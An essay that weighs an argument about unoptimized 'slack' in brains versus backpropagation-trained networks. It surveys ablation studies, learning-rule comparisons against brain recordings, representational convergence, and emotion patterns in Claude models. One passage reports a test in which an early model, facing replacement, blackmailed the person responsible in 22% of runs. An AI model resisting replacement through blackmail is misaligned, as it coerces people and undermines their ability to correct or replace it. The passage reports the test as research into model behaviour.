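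There is less evidence of harmful slack, but the largest effect is hard to dismiss. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), researchers searched for small sets of attention heads that language models would do better without. They then tested the models on problems they had not used in the search. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy with all heads | Accuracy with a few heads off |
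|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.40% | 83.50% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 82.57% | 84.92% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 75.75% | 77.05% |
| Writing short programs | 50.40% | 52.00% |

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers switched off a few attention heads in a model with 15 billion weights. This removed 44% of the model's arithmetic errors, and on one task it produced up to 271 more correct predictions. When they switched off too many heads, every correct prediction became wrong. The researchers suspect that several circuits in the model compete to produce the answer, and that removing some heads lets a better circuit determine it.

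These heads may help with other text, such as recipes or poetry, even though they make arithmetic worse. Training would then keep them for the same reason that it keeps the pattern with one bad case in a million. A test score also differs slightly from the loss, which depends on predictions of all kinds of text. But arithmetic isn't rare, and the model could probably learn to recognize it. If the model could have kept the heads for other text and ignored them when doing arithmetic, the missing exception is harmful slack that backpropagation failed to remove.

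This goes against the fourth premise if the premise means that trained networks have no harmful slack, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that brains have more of it. The reason for the slack would differ from the one orthonormal gives for brains. Whenever those heads contributed to an arithmetic error in training, backpropagation would have sent them a correction, however many layers lay between them and the output. The slack remained because the corrections were too weak or other examples outweighed them.

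## Whether the learning rule shows in the finished network

If brains keep unoptimized patterns because they learn locally, as orthonormal argues, local learning rules should leave such patterns in simulated networks too. Networks with the same design, task and training data but different learning rules should differ internally, and those trained by local rules should look more like brains. Researchers have made several such comparisons, mostly with small networks.

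### Measuring how alike two networks are

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron rarely works, because even two runs of the same training can put the same information in different neurons. Most methods instead measure how the responses to different inputs relate to one another within each network, then compare the results between networks.

A similarity matrix is a table of how alike a network's activity is for every pair of inputs. If a network responds similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a truck, the table shows this regardless of which neurons are involved. Researchers can make one table from a network and another from brain recordings of the same pictures, then correlate the two. A correlation of 1 means the pairs rank in the same order in both tables, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

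Procrustes distance compares the activity patterns themselves. It rotates or reflects one set of patterns to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the angle that remains:

distance = arccos( ⟨A, BQ⟩ / (|A| × |B|) )

A and B are tables of activity with one row per input, and Q is the rotation or reflection that best aligns B with A. ⟨A, BQ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Suppose two neurons respond to four inputs with activities (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the neurons swap roles in another network, the distance is 0, because a reflection undoes the swap. If the second neuron instead responds half as strongly, no rotation or reflection can undo the change, and the distance is arccos(3/3.16), or about 0.32.

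Both measures summarize activity over all the inputs tested, so they can easily miss a rare pattern. If a bad pattern affects one picture in 10,000, a set of 720 pictures has only a 7% chance of including an example. Even then, the pattern would affect just 719 of the 258,840 pairs in the similarity matrix, or less than 0.3%. Neither measure accounts for what the activity does, so a large difference between two networks may have no effect on their answers and a small one may matter a great deal. *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (Liu, Yang and Cueva, 2025) acknowledges that it is uncertain whether such measures capture the computations researchers care about.

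### Recurrent networks and monkey recordings

Liu, Yang and Cueva trained recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, on tasks that monkeys had performed while researchers recorded the animals' brain activity. They trained some networks with e-prop, the local rule that omits some of the routes by which a weight affects the result, and others with full backpropagation through time. They measured the Procrustes distance between each network's activity and the recordings, and compared networks of equal accuracy.

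They also varied the size of the starting weights. A scale of 1 is the usual size, and at 0 the recurrent and output weights all start at zero. These are the distances for a reaching task, where lower means closer to the monkeys:

| Scale of starting weights | Backpropagation through time | E-prop | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.529 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.407 | 0.467 |
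| 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.432 | 0.508 |

Changing the learning rule changed the distance between the networks and the monkeys by at most 0.014, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Changing the starting weights changed it by up to 0.063. An untrained network with starting weights of the usual size was almost as close to the monkeys as a trained network whose weights had started at zero. The team found that architecture could also matter more than the rule. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* shows that the size of the output weights before training can determine which of two internal regimes a network ends up in.

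The main comparison had only four runs per condition, so it could have missed a small difference between the rules. But any difference in the table went against orthonormal's prediction, since e-prop was never closer to the monkeys. The same was true in a separate comparison on three sets of recordings. The rules were nearly tied on two of them, and on the third, backpropagation reached a distance of 0.395 and e-prop 0.442, though results varied considerably between runs. Two halves of the recorded neurons in that third dataset were 0.401 apart, so the network trained with backpropagation was about as close to the recorded neurons as they were to one another.

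E-prop and backpropagation may give similar results because e-prop behaves partly like backpropagation with smaller steps. When the researchers lowered backpropagation's learning rate, its networks became more like those trained with e-prop. But networks trained by cruder methods, either random variation of neurons or simulated evolution, matched the recordings less closely at the same accuracy.

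The researchers point out that their study can't identify the brain's learning rule, because several rules may lead to similar activity by the end of training.

### The disputed result about early vision

In 2026, Nils Leutenegger reported that the learning rule clearly affects how closely a network resembles V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. Over the following months, Leutenegger withdrew most of that claim.

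The project began in April with *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*. Leutenegger trained small image networks with four rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). He then compared the networks' similarity matrices with those from brain scans of three people who looked at 720 pictures of objects. An untrained network resembled V1 more closely (a correlation of 0.053) than one trained with backpropagation (0.022).

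In May, Leutenegger described in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* how the resemblance to early visual cortex changed during training. After one pass through the training images, networks trained with backpropagation had lost 90% of it, compared with 25% for predictive coding and 31% for STDP. He concluded that global error signals reshape early layers more than local rules do, which one could have predicted from Orthonormal's argument.

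An August correction traced the result to a software defect. The networks contained layers that rescale activity, and during measurement these layers should have used fixed settings stored in training. In the predictive coding and STDP networks, they instead rescaled each batch of pictures according to that batch's own statistics. This removed the very drift in activity that the study was trying to measure. With the defect repaired, the change in resemblance over the whole of training was as follows:

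| Rule | With the defect | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| Predictive coding | +0.001 | −0.040 |
| STDP | +0.004 | −0.018 |

Predictive coding now did worse than backpropagation, but this is weak evidence about predictive coding as a learning rule, because training in this implementation moved the first layer's weights by only about 2% and didn't change the third layer at all. Leutenegger suspects the decline came from the rescaling layers.

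A companion paper, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, identified another problem. The networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison with the brain used images 224 pixels wide. When Leutenegger measured the networks at 32 pixels, those trained with backpropagation resembled V1 about as much after training as before. Those trained with predictive coding and feedback alignment still lost some of their resemblance.

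The paper also shows how little these scores can distinguish. Each picture's average brightness alone had a correlation of 0.054 with V1, as high as the best network's. When Leutenegger compared each person's similarity matrix with the average of the other two, the correlation was only 0.051.

In November, Leutenegger tested whether even the general decline with training was real. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* compares the untrained network with backpropagation in 28 different analyses of the same data. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and backpropagation in 9, while the other 14 were inconclusive. In a second dataset, from eight people, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network with the standard normalization.

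The untrained network's original advantage came mostly from a response pattern common to all the pictures. If an analysis leaves this pattern in, the responses to two pictures look similar mainly because both are strong, whatever the pictures show. Removing the shared pattern cut the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005.

Leutenegger also used a different method, which predicts the response at each point in V1 from a network's activity. With this method, the network trained by backpropagation predicted V1 better than the untrained network and the networks trained by the other three rules. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, however, because the networks were not equally good at their task. In the April paper, the backpropagation network classified 75.0% of test images correctly, compared with 57.4% for STDP, 56.7% for predictive coding and 38.8% for feedback alignment.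 A simple map of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks.

Even a reliable result about V1 would have been weak evidence for orthonormal's argument, because that argument concerns patterns far from the senses. The scans also covered a later visual area that responds to objects, where networks trained with backpropagation, predictive coding and STDP all matched the brain better than the untrained network did. Leutenegger found no clear difference there between any two of the trained networks, but the scores were even lower than in V1, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

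### Differences that do appear

Some learning rules produce different internals even when the networks give the same answers. In *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020) continuously varied the strength and sign of feedback from the output and the amount of Hebbian learning. Gradient descent, a form of predictive coding and several Hebbian rules are all combinations of these settings.

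The networks learned the properties of eight plants and animals, such as whether each could fly or had roots. The inputs did not indicate which items were related, so a hidden layer could group the oak with the pine only if information about the correct answers had reached it. Networks trained with most of the rules learned the task perfectly, but their similarity matrices differed. The hidden layer reflected the family tree of plants and animals when the rule was close to gradient descent, but not when learning was strongly Hebbian, even though the answers were still correct.

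Such a difference doesn't affect performance at the end of training, but it can become harmful when the network learns something new. The team taught trained networks a new property of the oak and checked which other items they extended it to. Networks trained by gradient descent extended it in line with the family tree. One of the other rules had given closely related items, such as the oak and the pine, opposing patterns of activity, and its networks extended the property in ways that didn't fit the tree.

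The study also compared how the networks learned with how children learn. Children learn broad categories before narrow ones, sometimes advance in stages, and temporarily hold false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. Rules near gradient descent, including some with moderate Hebbian learning, produced all three patterns, but rules with strong Hebbian learning did not. This suggests that human learning is closer to gradient descent than orthonormal's picture implies, though the evidence comes from one small artificial task. Cao and colleagues note that Hebbian learning might do better if the inputs contained the family tree.

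Similar limits appear in image recognition. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) attributes a gap in accuracy to the failure of Hebbian and similar rules to strengthen connections from the edges of handwritten digits. Digits differ most at their edges, and many share the pixels in the middle. Forward-forward networks also differ visibly from those trained with backpropagation, because their deeper layers tend to duplicate one another.

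*Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest evidence that local rules can leave a network worse off. It compares recurrent networks trained on three tasks with backpropagation through time and with three local rules, including e-prop. Training accuracy was mostly similar, but the networks trained with local rules had a larger drop in accuracy on new examples, and the size of the drop varied more from run to run.

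These networks had also tended to settle in sharper minima. A minimum is a set of weights from which no small change lowers the loss, and it is sharp if small changes raise the loss steeply. Large steps can prevent a network from settling in a sharp minimum. Suppose the loss near a minimum is 15 × w², where w is a weight's distance from its best value. The gradient is 30 × w, so a step of size 0.1 changes w by −3w. A weight that starts at 1 moves to −2, then to 4, and keeps getting farther from its best value. With a step of size 0.01, it moves to 0.7, then to 0.49, and settles toward 0.

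Local rules that only approximate the gradient make less progress along it. In this study, each update moved the weights between 2% and 30% as far in the direction of the gradient as backpropagation would have. Raising the learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because it also enlarges the part of the update that points elsewhere, and training becomes unstable.

To test this explanation, the researchers shortened backpropagation's steps to match. Its networks then settled in similarly sharp minima and did worse on new examples. The cause was therefore the short steps rather than locality itself, so a local rule that follows the gradient closely, as equilibrium propagation can, might avoid the problem. A sharp minimum is a property of the whole network rather than a particular bad habit that error signals failed to reach.

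Networks can differ in their representations without differing in how they work. McMahan, Kleinman and Kao (2021), in *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, found that in decision-making tasks the learning rule affected the patterns of activity but not the structure of the stable states the activity moves toward.

According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), networks trained on simple memory tasks consistently store information as steady activity, while recordings from brains show that activity during memory can change a great deal. This fits the idea that brains keep more complicated structure than a task requires. But the learning rule is only one possible cause, because brains also differ from these networks in their wiring, their noise and the many other tasks they perform.

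### Reading the rule from the course of learning

The rule is easier to recognize while a network is still changing. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 networks with two versions of gradient descent and two rules, including feedback alignment, that avoid copying the forward weights. They recorded simple statistics for each layer during training, such as the average and spread of its activity, and trained a classifier to identify the rule from them.

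Their best classifier rarely confused one rule with another, and it was still fairly accurate on architectures not included in its training. It could also distinguish rules that gave similar accuracy. Measurements of activity remained more reliable than measurements of the weights when the researchers added noise or sampled only some of the neurons. They estimate that recordings from several hundred neurons, taken at wide intervals during learning, might be enough to identify a rule in an animal.

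Recordings from a finished brain are much less informative. Nayebi and colleagues cite work by Kunin and colleagues in which averaged activity from the visual cortex of adult monkeys was not enough to distinguish many types of learning rule, even with the architecture fixed. So similar activity at the end of training doesn't prove that two networks learned the same way. And recognizing a rule from its statistics doesn't show that it leaves more slack.

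### An experiment on harmful patterns

None of these studies measured whether a particular harmful pattern survives training. Researchers could test this by adding one to a network and seeing how long it lasts.

**Planting the pattern.** The researchers could train a network of about a dozen layers to judge business contracts from a list of features. They would then add a neuron that fires for contracts signed on a Friday and lowers the network's rating of them, like the man's superstition. In the new training data, the day of the week would make no difference to a contract's value. The added neuron would therefore cause an error on every Friday contract, with no benefit to offset it, and the network could become more accurate by losing it.

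The experiment would change one thing at a time. Each rule would train an identical copy of this network on the same examples in the same order. In different versions, the added neuron would be two, five or ten layers from the output, with the same initial effect on the rating. Friday contracts would make up one example in 100 or one in 10,000. In another version they would never appear, which would show whether ordinary training wears the habit away by itself.

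The researchers would use backpropagation as the baseline and compare it with local rules that differ in how much information about an error reaches distant neurons. Examples are predictive coding that settles completely, predictive coding that stops early, and a broadcast reward. Following Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, they should also run backpropagation with shortened steps, because otherwise they might mistake slow learning for an effect of locality. They should compare the networks when all are equally accurate on ordinary contracts.

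The researchers could check errors on Friday contracts to see whether the habit still does harm. They should also switch the added neuron off and on and measure how the rating changes. If the errors have stopped because later layers cancel the neuron's effect, the habit remains as neutral slack, which does no harm.

In the chain of three weights, w1 got about 1% of backpropagation's correction after two settling steps and about 35% after twenty. If those proportions held throughout training, a habit that backpropagation removed after 100 errors would last for roughly 10,000 errors with two settling steps and roughly 290 with twenty.

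If Orthonormal's second premise is right, a habit further from the output will survive more errors under local rules, while under backpropagation its distance will matter little. If distance matters only when settling stops early, the argument would depend on how long cortical neurons have to settle, not on whether they learn locally. If rare habits survive equally well at every distance and under every rule, rarity is enough to explain why people keep their superstitions. The researchers would also need to check that backpropagation's gradient was about equally strong at each distance, since small weights can shrink it.

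An easier test could use networks that already exist. The ImageNet network that Kerjan and colleagues trained with equilibrium propagation was nearly as accurate as its counterpart trained with backpropagation. Researchers could search both networks for neurons whose removal improves accuracy on half of the test images, then check the improvement on the other half. Because equilibrium propagation closely approximates the gradient, the two networks might well contain similar numbers of harmful neurons. Forward-forward would provide a stronger contrast, but its networks are usually much less accurate, so it would be harder to distinguish patterns that training failed to remove from abilities that the network never learned.

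## Where human-like structure in a trained AI could come from

When researchers changed only the learning rule, a network's resemblance to a brain changed very little. An AI model's internal workings could still be like or unlike a human's for other reasons. Orthonormal's fifth premise, that people's intuitions about inner life mislead them about AI models, depends on those reasons as well as on backpropagation.

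### What would count as human-like

Human-like output doesn't prove human-like structure. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) mention in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Many people could truthfully write that sentence, but a model can't, because it has no body.

Internal structure can resemble a human's in three respects, which researchers can test separately. For fear, the tests would be:

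- **Same concept.** Some pattern of activity appears whenever a text involves fear, whatever words it uses.
- **Same relations.** That pattern is closer to the pattern for anxiety than to the one for joy.
- **Same causal role.** Danger produces the pattern, and the pattern produces caution.

A system can pass the second test and fail the third. A thesaurus lists "fear" near "anxiety", but neither entry makes it avoid anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise argues that understanding a model's representations requires knowing how they operate within the whole system.

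### Five possible sources

| Source | What to expect if it matters |
|---|---|
| Training on human text | Human-like structure wherever it helps to predict what people write |
| A shared world and shared tasks | Similar concepts in any capable learner, even one that never saw human text |
| Architecture | Networks of one design resemble each other before any training, and differ from brains however long they train |
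| The learning rule | Networks that differ only in their rule differ in how closely they resemble brains |
| Drives supplied by evolution | Models have concepts of hunger and pain but not the drives themselves |

The learning rule has the least evidence behind it, since the starting weights mattered more in the comparison with monkey recordings.

### The mimic species

In an earlier argument about GPT-3, orthonormal doubted that training on human text would make a model human-like inside. Humans are alike because they have similar brains and learn to succeed in the same environment. Species that evolve separately under the same pressures, such as sharks and dolphins, are alike in some ways but not others. A mimic is under different pressures from the species it copies. A hoverfly has a wasp's stripes but no sting, because the stripes are enough to deter birds.

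GPT-3 probably had a different architecture from the brain, and it learned to imitate people rather than to live as they do. Orthonormal therefore expected it to be very alien internally and to stop acting human when its actions took it outside its training data.

The opposing view is that text prediction tests a mimic far more thoroughly than a bird tests a hoverfly. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the customer's emotional state can predict the next words better. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* goes further, arguing that the brain also learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, and that in both cases the best way to predict is to build a model of the world.

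The same essay concedes that prediction leaves some choices open. One Claude model tracks its position in a line of text using helix-shaped patterns in six dimensions, and some brain cells that track location form doughnut-shaped patterns. Neither shape would be easy to guess from the task. Prediction may therefore determine what a model has to represent without determining how the model represents it.

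Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. A detective novelist knows the murderer from the start, while someone predicting the next page has to work it out from the clues. A language model must do this for millions of authors, each of whom only has to be one person. Orthonormal similarly argued that imitating human patterns may take more cognitive power than having them. Training therefore pushes a model to represent people in detail, but what develops might be closer to a novelist's understanding of characters than to a copy of any one mind.

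### Do capable models converge?

If the world shapes what learners represent, models should become more alike as they improve, whatever data they learn from. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening. The paper predicts convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because larger networks are more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

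For one family of learners, they calculated what the shared representation would be. The similarity between two things, a and b, becomes

log( P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

plus a constant, where P(a and b) is the probability that the two occur close together. Suppose red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%. Chance would put them together in 1%, so the ratio is 4 and the similarity is about 1.4. If red and an equally common blue appear together in only 0.5% of scenes, their similarity is about −0.7. Now suppose captions mention colours exactly when photographs show them. A learner that sees only captions and one that sees only photographs would then arrive at the same numbers. The proof needs this kind of perfect correspondence, which real captions don't have.

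The prediction nevertheless does well for colour. Language models trained on text place colours at distances that closely match those in human perception, and Huh and colleagues got roughly the same layout by counting which colours occur together in images. Human colour perception depends on light-sensitive cells in the eye, which a language model lacks, so the matching relations have different causes.

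Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to the picture's own caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1. Chance would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 pictures in the test. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement.

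### What survives the critics

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies width and depth as two causes of higher similarity scores that have nothing to do with convergence. Unrelated networks with more neurons per layer score higher on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities in two models. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Going from 12 layers to 40 in both models raises the number of chances for a high score from 144 to 1,600.

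The team estimated how much of each score was due to chance by shuffling the data so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, then repeating the whole procedure. After this correction, most of the convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. The models still agreed about which items are neighbours, but no longer about distances. For example, if one model places three animals at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a dog and another places the same animals at 1, 10 and 100, the models agree on the order but not on the distances.

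*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then compared nearest neighbours using far more data. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 captioned pictures, but only 0.8% among 15 million. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the closest 1%, which might include any picture of a car. Ten out of 15 million are much closer matches, and at this level the two models matched on different details. The vision model's neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car. When the researchers instead compared the closest 1% at every dataset size, agreement stayed stable.

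They also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't explain the whole gap.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies conflict partly because they measure different things. In a larger set of pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are closer, which explains at least part of the drop. They also found that correcting a best match over many layers can itself remove a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned an upward trend with size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

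The drop can't be only an effect of the measure, though. In Koepke and colleagues' study, pairs of models with the same modality, such as two language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours when the sets were larger. The evidence supports the idea that a shared world gives rise to broad categories, but offers much less support for fine detail. It also comes from comparing AI models with one another, and they have more in common than a model and a human do.

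Language models are similar partly because they share an architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. By this measure, training made the models less alike. The comparison probably overstates the role of architecture, because random layers may preserve much of the similarity already present in the inputs, and because width inflates CKA. Still, it means that a high CKA score between two transformers is weak evidence that both have learned the structure of the world.

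### Language models and brain recordings

Comparing models with brains is a more direct test. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the Platonic hypothesis predicts that if brains share the same ideal representation, then larger models, models trained on more kinds of task, and models that handle both images and text should all match brain activity better.

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening to language. They fitted a linear formula that predicts brain responses from a model's activity, then tested it on new sentences. In one set of brain scans, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that wasn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better, which fits the idea that brains and language models share the task of predicting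 words.

However, some models with random weights also predicted brain activity fairly well, which is hard to explain by learning. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed the same recordings in 2024 and found that the earlier method had put neighbouring moments of a recording into both the fitting data and the test data. Because brain activity changes slowly, a feature that recorded only how close together two moments were predicted it better than the language models did. When they split the data more strictly, sentence length and position accounted for everything that the untrained models predicted in the main set of scans. Those two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the trained model predicted.

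*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", even between models and the human brain. For language, that seems too strong. Brain recordings suggest that brains and models both track word meanings and something about sentence structure, but a formula can predict one from the other without any similarity in how they work. Its success is better evidence of shared information than of shared causal roles.

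### Emotion patterns that affect behaviour

Researchers can test causal roles directly in an AI model by changing its activity and observing what happens. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with characters who felt that emotion. To find the pattern characteristic of an emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the kinds of variation that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

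The patterns pass the test for concepts fairly well. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" became stronger as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although almost nothing else in the message changed.

The relations between emotions also look human. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Across the 45 emotions that had both a Claude pattern and human ratings, the main direction of variation among Claude's patterns correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found a similar circular arrangement, with directions that correlate with human ratings of 44,728 words. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) cites work that recovered the valence pattern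 in two open models, while arousal depended more on which stories the researchers used. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the arrangement surprising, since a simple model of word meanings might show it too.

The causal results are more informative. The team asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a rating like a chess player's. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, this means that an activity the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile".

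In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and knew a secret it could use to blackmail the person responsible. It did so in 22% of runs. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports that adding the "desperate" pattern raised this rate and adding "calm" lowered it. Moderate anger also led to more blackmail, but under strong anger the model revealed the secret to the whole company and lost its leverage. Desperation makes some people cut corners, and rage can make them act against their own interests, so these patterns affect the model's behavior in some of the same ways that emotions affect human behavior.

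Strong interventions can also make a model's output incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing activity toward joy left the writing fluent, but pushing it toward anger produced garbled profanity. Three raters who weren't told the intended emotion still recognized it every time.

The mechanism differs from a human's in at least one way. A person's bad mood can last for hours, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no pattern that stays active to hold the assistant's emotional state. They trained a classifier to detect such a state in dialogues, and it identified a character's hidden emotion 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. The emotion patterns mostly reflect whatever matters for the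 next few words. A transformer can retrieve them from earlier in the conversation when they become relevant, so it can behave as if a mood had lasted without keeping one active. The mimicry argument is partly right here, because a different mechanism produces a similar result.

Anthropic reports that the emotion-related patterns come from the first stage of training, on mostly human text, and that later training changes when they are active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training made "broody" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. This suggests that human text is the main source of the patterns, though nobody has compared the model with one trained on text without emotions. In *How emotions affect LLMs*, Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether such computations can reveal anything about those in brains.

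### Drives without a body

Evolution gave humans some goals as well as a way of learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in which one part of the brain learns almost anything and another, mostly hardwired part sets the goals and rewards that direct the learning. A hungry baby, for example, wants food without having to learn to want it from text.

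A language model has no such hardwired part. It can learn from text how hungry people behave, and Sofroniew and colleagues expect models to represent hunger and fatigue as concepts, but a model has no blood sugar that could fall and activate them. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay, argues that genes can easily build reward circuits that run throughout life, whereas gradient descent would struggle to build an equivalent inside a network. It therefore predicts that a model's values will follow its training data. The argument about circuits is only a conjecture, and developers also train models with rewards that the developers choose. Either way, a missing drive would not result from how thoroughly training corrects errors.

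### From "no slack" to "not human-like"

Even if brains keep many patterns that error signals never reach and trained networks keep none, networks could still be like humans inside. This difference would rule out similarity only in traits that people have because their brains failed to correct them.

The gradient pushes a model to represent traits that affect what people write. If knowing that a character is desperate helps predict the next sentence, then training that optimizes the model more thoroughly should produce a better representation of desperation.

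Even human mistakes can help a model predict what people write. A man who refuses to sign anything on a Friday may have a superstition that his own errors never corrected. A model trained to predict his emails would have a higher loss if it ignored that superstition. But it only has to represent that he won't sign, which doesn't require any reluctance of its own.

Anchoring is a cognitive bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates toward it, even when the number is irrelevant. In a 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

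Suppose a model learns from 100 texts that mention a high number before an estimate. In 90 of them a person is guessing, and the guess is 20 points too high. The other 10 are reference works that give the correct figure. If the model applies the same shift to every text, the shift with the lowest total squared error is 18 points, which gives 90 × 2² + 10 × 18² = 3,600. If it applies a shift of 20 for people who are guessing and 0 for reference works, the error is zero. The gradient therefore pushes the model toward keeping an accurate estimate and adding the human mistake where a human is likely to make it.

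Tversky and Kahneman explained the human bias differently. They thought people start from the number they have seen and adjust too little, so they may never form an accurate estimate. The person and the model would give the same answer, but the number would have a different causal role in each.

A model might not learn to tell the two kinds of text apart, and it would then keep the shift of 18 everywhere, including in its own answers. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay, asserts that current networks reproduce human heuristics and biases, but it gives no data, and a model's answers alone couldn't settle the matter. Researchers would have to put an irrelevant number into a question, find the activity that represents the model's estimate, and check whether an accurate estimate exists alongside the shifted one.

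Anchoring may be a useful habit in humans, too, rather than an unoptimized pattern. In ordinary conversation, a number someone mentions just before a question is often relevant, so leaning toward it could reduce errors overall. If the habit usually helps, a model could acquire it for the same reason a person does.

### Which traits the slack argument bears on

| Human trait | What the slack argument implies about a model |
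|---|---|
| Grouping dogs with wolves rather than trucks | Nothing, because the grouping is useful to any learner |
| Cutting corners when desperate | Nothing, because it helps to predict what people do |
| Anchoring, if it is useful overall | Nothing, because a model could learn it for the same reason |
| Anchoring, if errors never reached its source | A model may imitate it by a different mechanism |
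| A private quirk that leaves no trace in text | A model probably lacks it |
| Hunger as a drive | Nothing, because evolution supplied it |

The argument therefore applies to only two of these six cases. For it to support the fifth premise, orthonormal would need to show that what people recognize as inner life consists largely of leftovers, but the emotion results suggest that at least some of it is useful for predicting text.

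Leaving more unoptimized patterns in a model wouldn't make it more human, because the patterns depend on what the learner went through. A person's might come from childhood, while a network's might come from a crude method that it learned early in training and never quite lost. A model could keep as many of these patterns as a brain does and share hardly any with a human.

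## Whether a language model's reports about itself reflect its internals

Orthonormal first used the slack argument to warn about self-reports, meaning what a person or a model says about its own internal states, but weakened the warning during the discussion. Backpropagation shapes everything upstream of a model's answer toward a good final response, including whatever happens inside the model when someone asks it to introspect. Human introspection is less thoroughly shaped toward what the person says, so people shouldn't read a model's self-reports as they would a person's.

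Suppose the people who rate a model's answers prefer it to sound calm. Training can satisfy them by making the model calmer internally or by changing only what it says. The loss is the same either way, so the model's statement "I feel calm" is weak evidence that it is calm.

Orthonormal also suggested that people introspect partly because paying attention to their beliefs helps those beliefs correct one another, which changes the brain. A model can't change itself this way during a conversation because its weights are fixed.

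Thane had objected that slack would hold mostly noise, while training may favour accurate introspection because it is useful. For example, a model that can tell when it is unsure of a date can look it up. The forum post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* argues instead that models have little use for introspection, because they learn by predicting text from other systems. A commenter there added that humans probably evolved to introspect well because they teach skills by putting their own thinking into words. If so, people may have an advantage in introspection that doesn't come from their learning rule.

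Thane also replied that a self-description can make itself true. If a model believes it is cautious and consults that belief before every action, it will act cautiously.

### How well people report on themselves

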